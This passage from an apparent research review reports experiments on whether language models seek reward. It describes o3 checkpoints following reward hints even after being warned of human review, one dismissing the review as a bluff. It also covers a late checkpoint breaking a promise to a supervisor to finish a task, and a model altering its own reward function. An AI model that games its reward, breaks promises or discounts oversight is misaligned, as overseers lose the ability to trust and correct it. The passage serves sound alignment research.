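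The model's three kinds are idealised patterns with nearly maximal fitness, and most agents with a measured gap are less fit than that. The CoinRun agent and the Pong agents that watched the opponent's paddle look more like kludges. When training leaves more slack, a kludge doesn't have to match a fitness-seeker's score to survive. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also names important influences that the model leaves out, including an AI's own reflection on its goals and the culture that AI systems might develop by communicating.

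### Testing whether language models seek reward

Reward hacking alone doesn't show what goal a model is pursuing. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit during reinforcement learning. A model could do this because it is pursuing reward, or because training has strengthened one particular trick.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a more direct test on o3 checkpoints from before safety training. The prompt paired an instruction with a hint that a different answer would earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early one did when the hint mentioned a "score" or "grade", but not when it used a label that suggested something bad, such as "cost". The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even after the researchers told it that this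 would be misaligned and that a person would review its reasoning. In some of these cases, it reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff.

A model might treat such a hint as a test or as a puzzle to solve. Højmark and colleagues avoided this by changing what the model believed about its grader without mentioning it in the prompt. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one version, the grader preferred a certain coding style and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other version reversed the preferences. The measure is

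grader gap = (how often the model uses the style when the grader prefers it) − (how often it does so when the other authority prefers it).

If the rates are 90% and 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. Without a second authority, a model might adopt the grader's style because it assumed users wanted it too.

To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. On one coding style, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

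They then tested four o3 checkpoints. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader grew during training, while preferences between the other authorities changed much less. On two of the four main sets, the evidence for an increase was mixed.

In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it couldn't complete its task without that tool.

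| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading the documents. Most of its change therefore came from behaving much better after it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. This supports Christiano's expectation that training can make a capable model more responsive to what it predicts will be rewarded.

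The late checkpoint broke its promise in order to finish the task, so it never had to choose between reward and the task. Its behavior therefore doesn't show that the model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. In his 2025 prediction, Turner asked for a system that reliably chose reward over completing the task and tried to influence the reward signal. As evidence against this, he cited an Anthropic experiment in which, by his count, a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

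The tests also don't measure how much reward the model received. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, the same team notes that a reward-seeker can behave well without reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues do mention an Anthropic result that more closely links a model's aim to how much reward it receives. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader, the model received less reward in training, so at least some of its reward apparently depended on keeping track of the grader.

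Finding out why a model follows its grader is harder. Redwood Research proposes honestly offering a model control over its own reward in a closed environment. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept, while a schemer should decline to avoid detection. But the test works only if the model believes the offer. According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, almost any question about reward led the late o3 checkpoint to reason at length about what its testers really wanted, and its answers could support nearly any interpretation.
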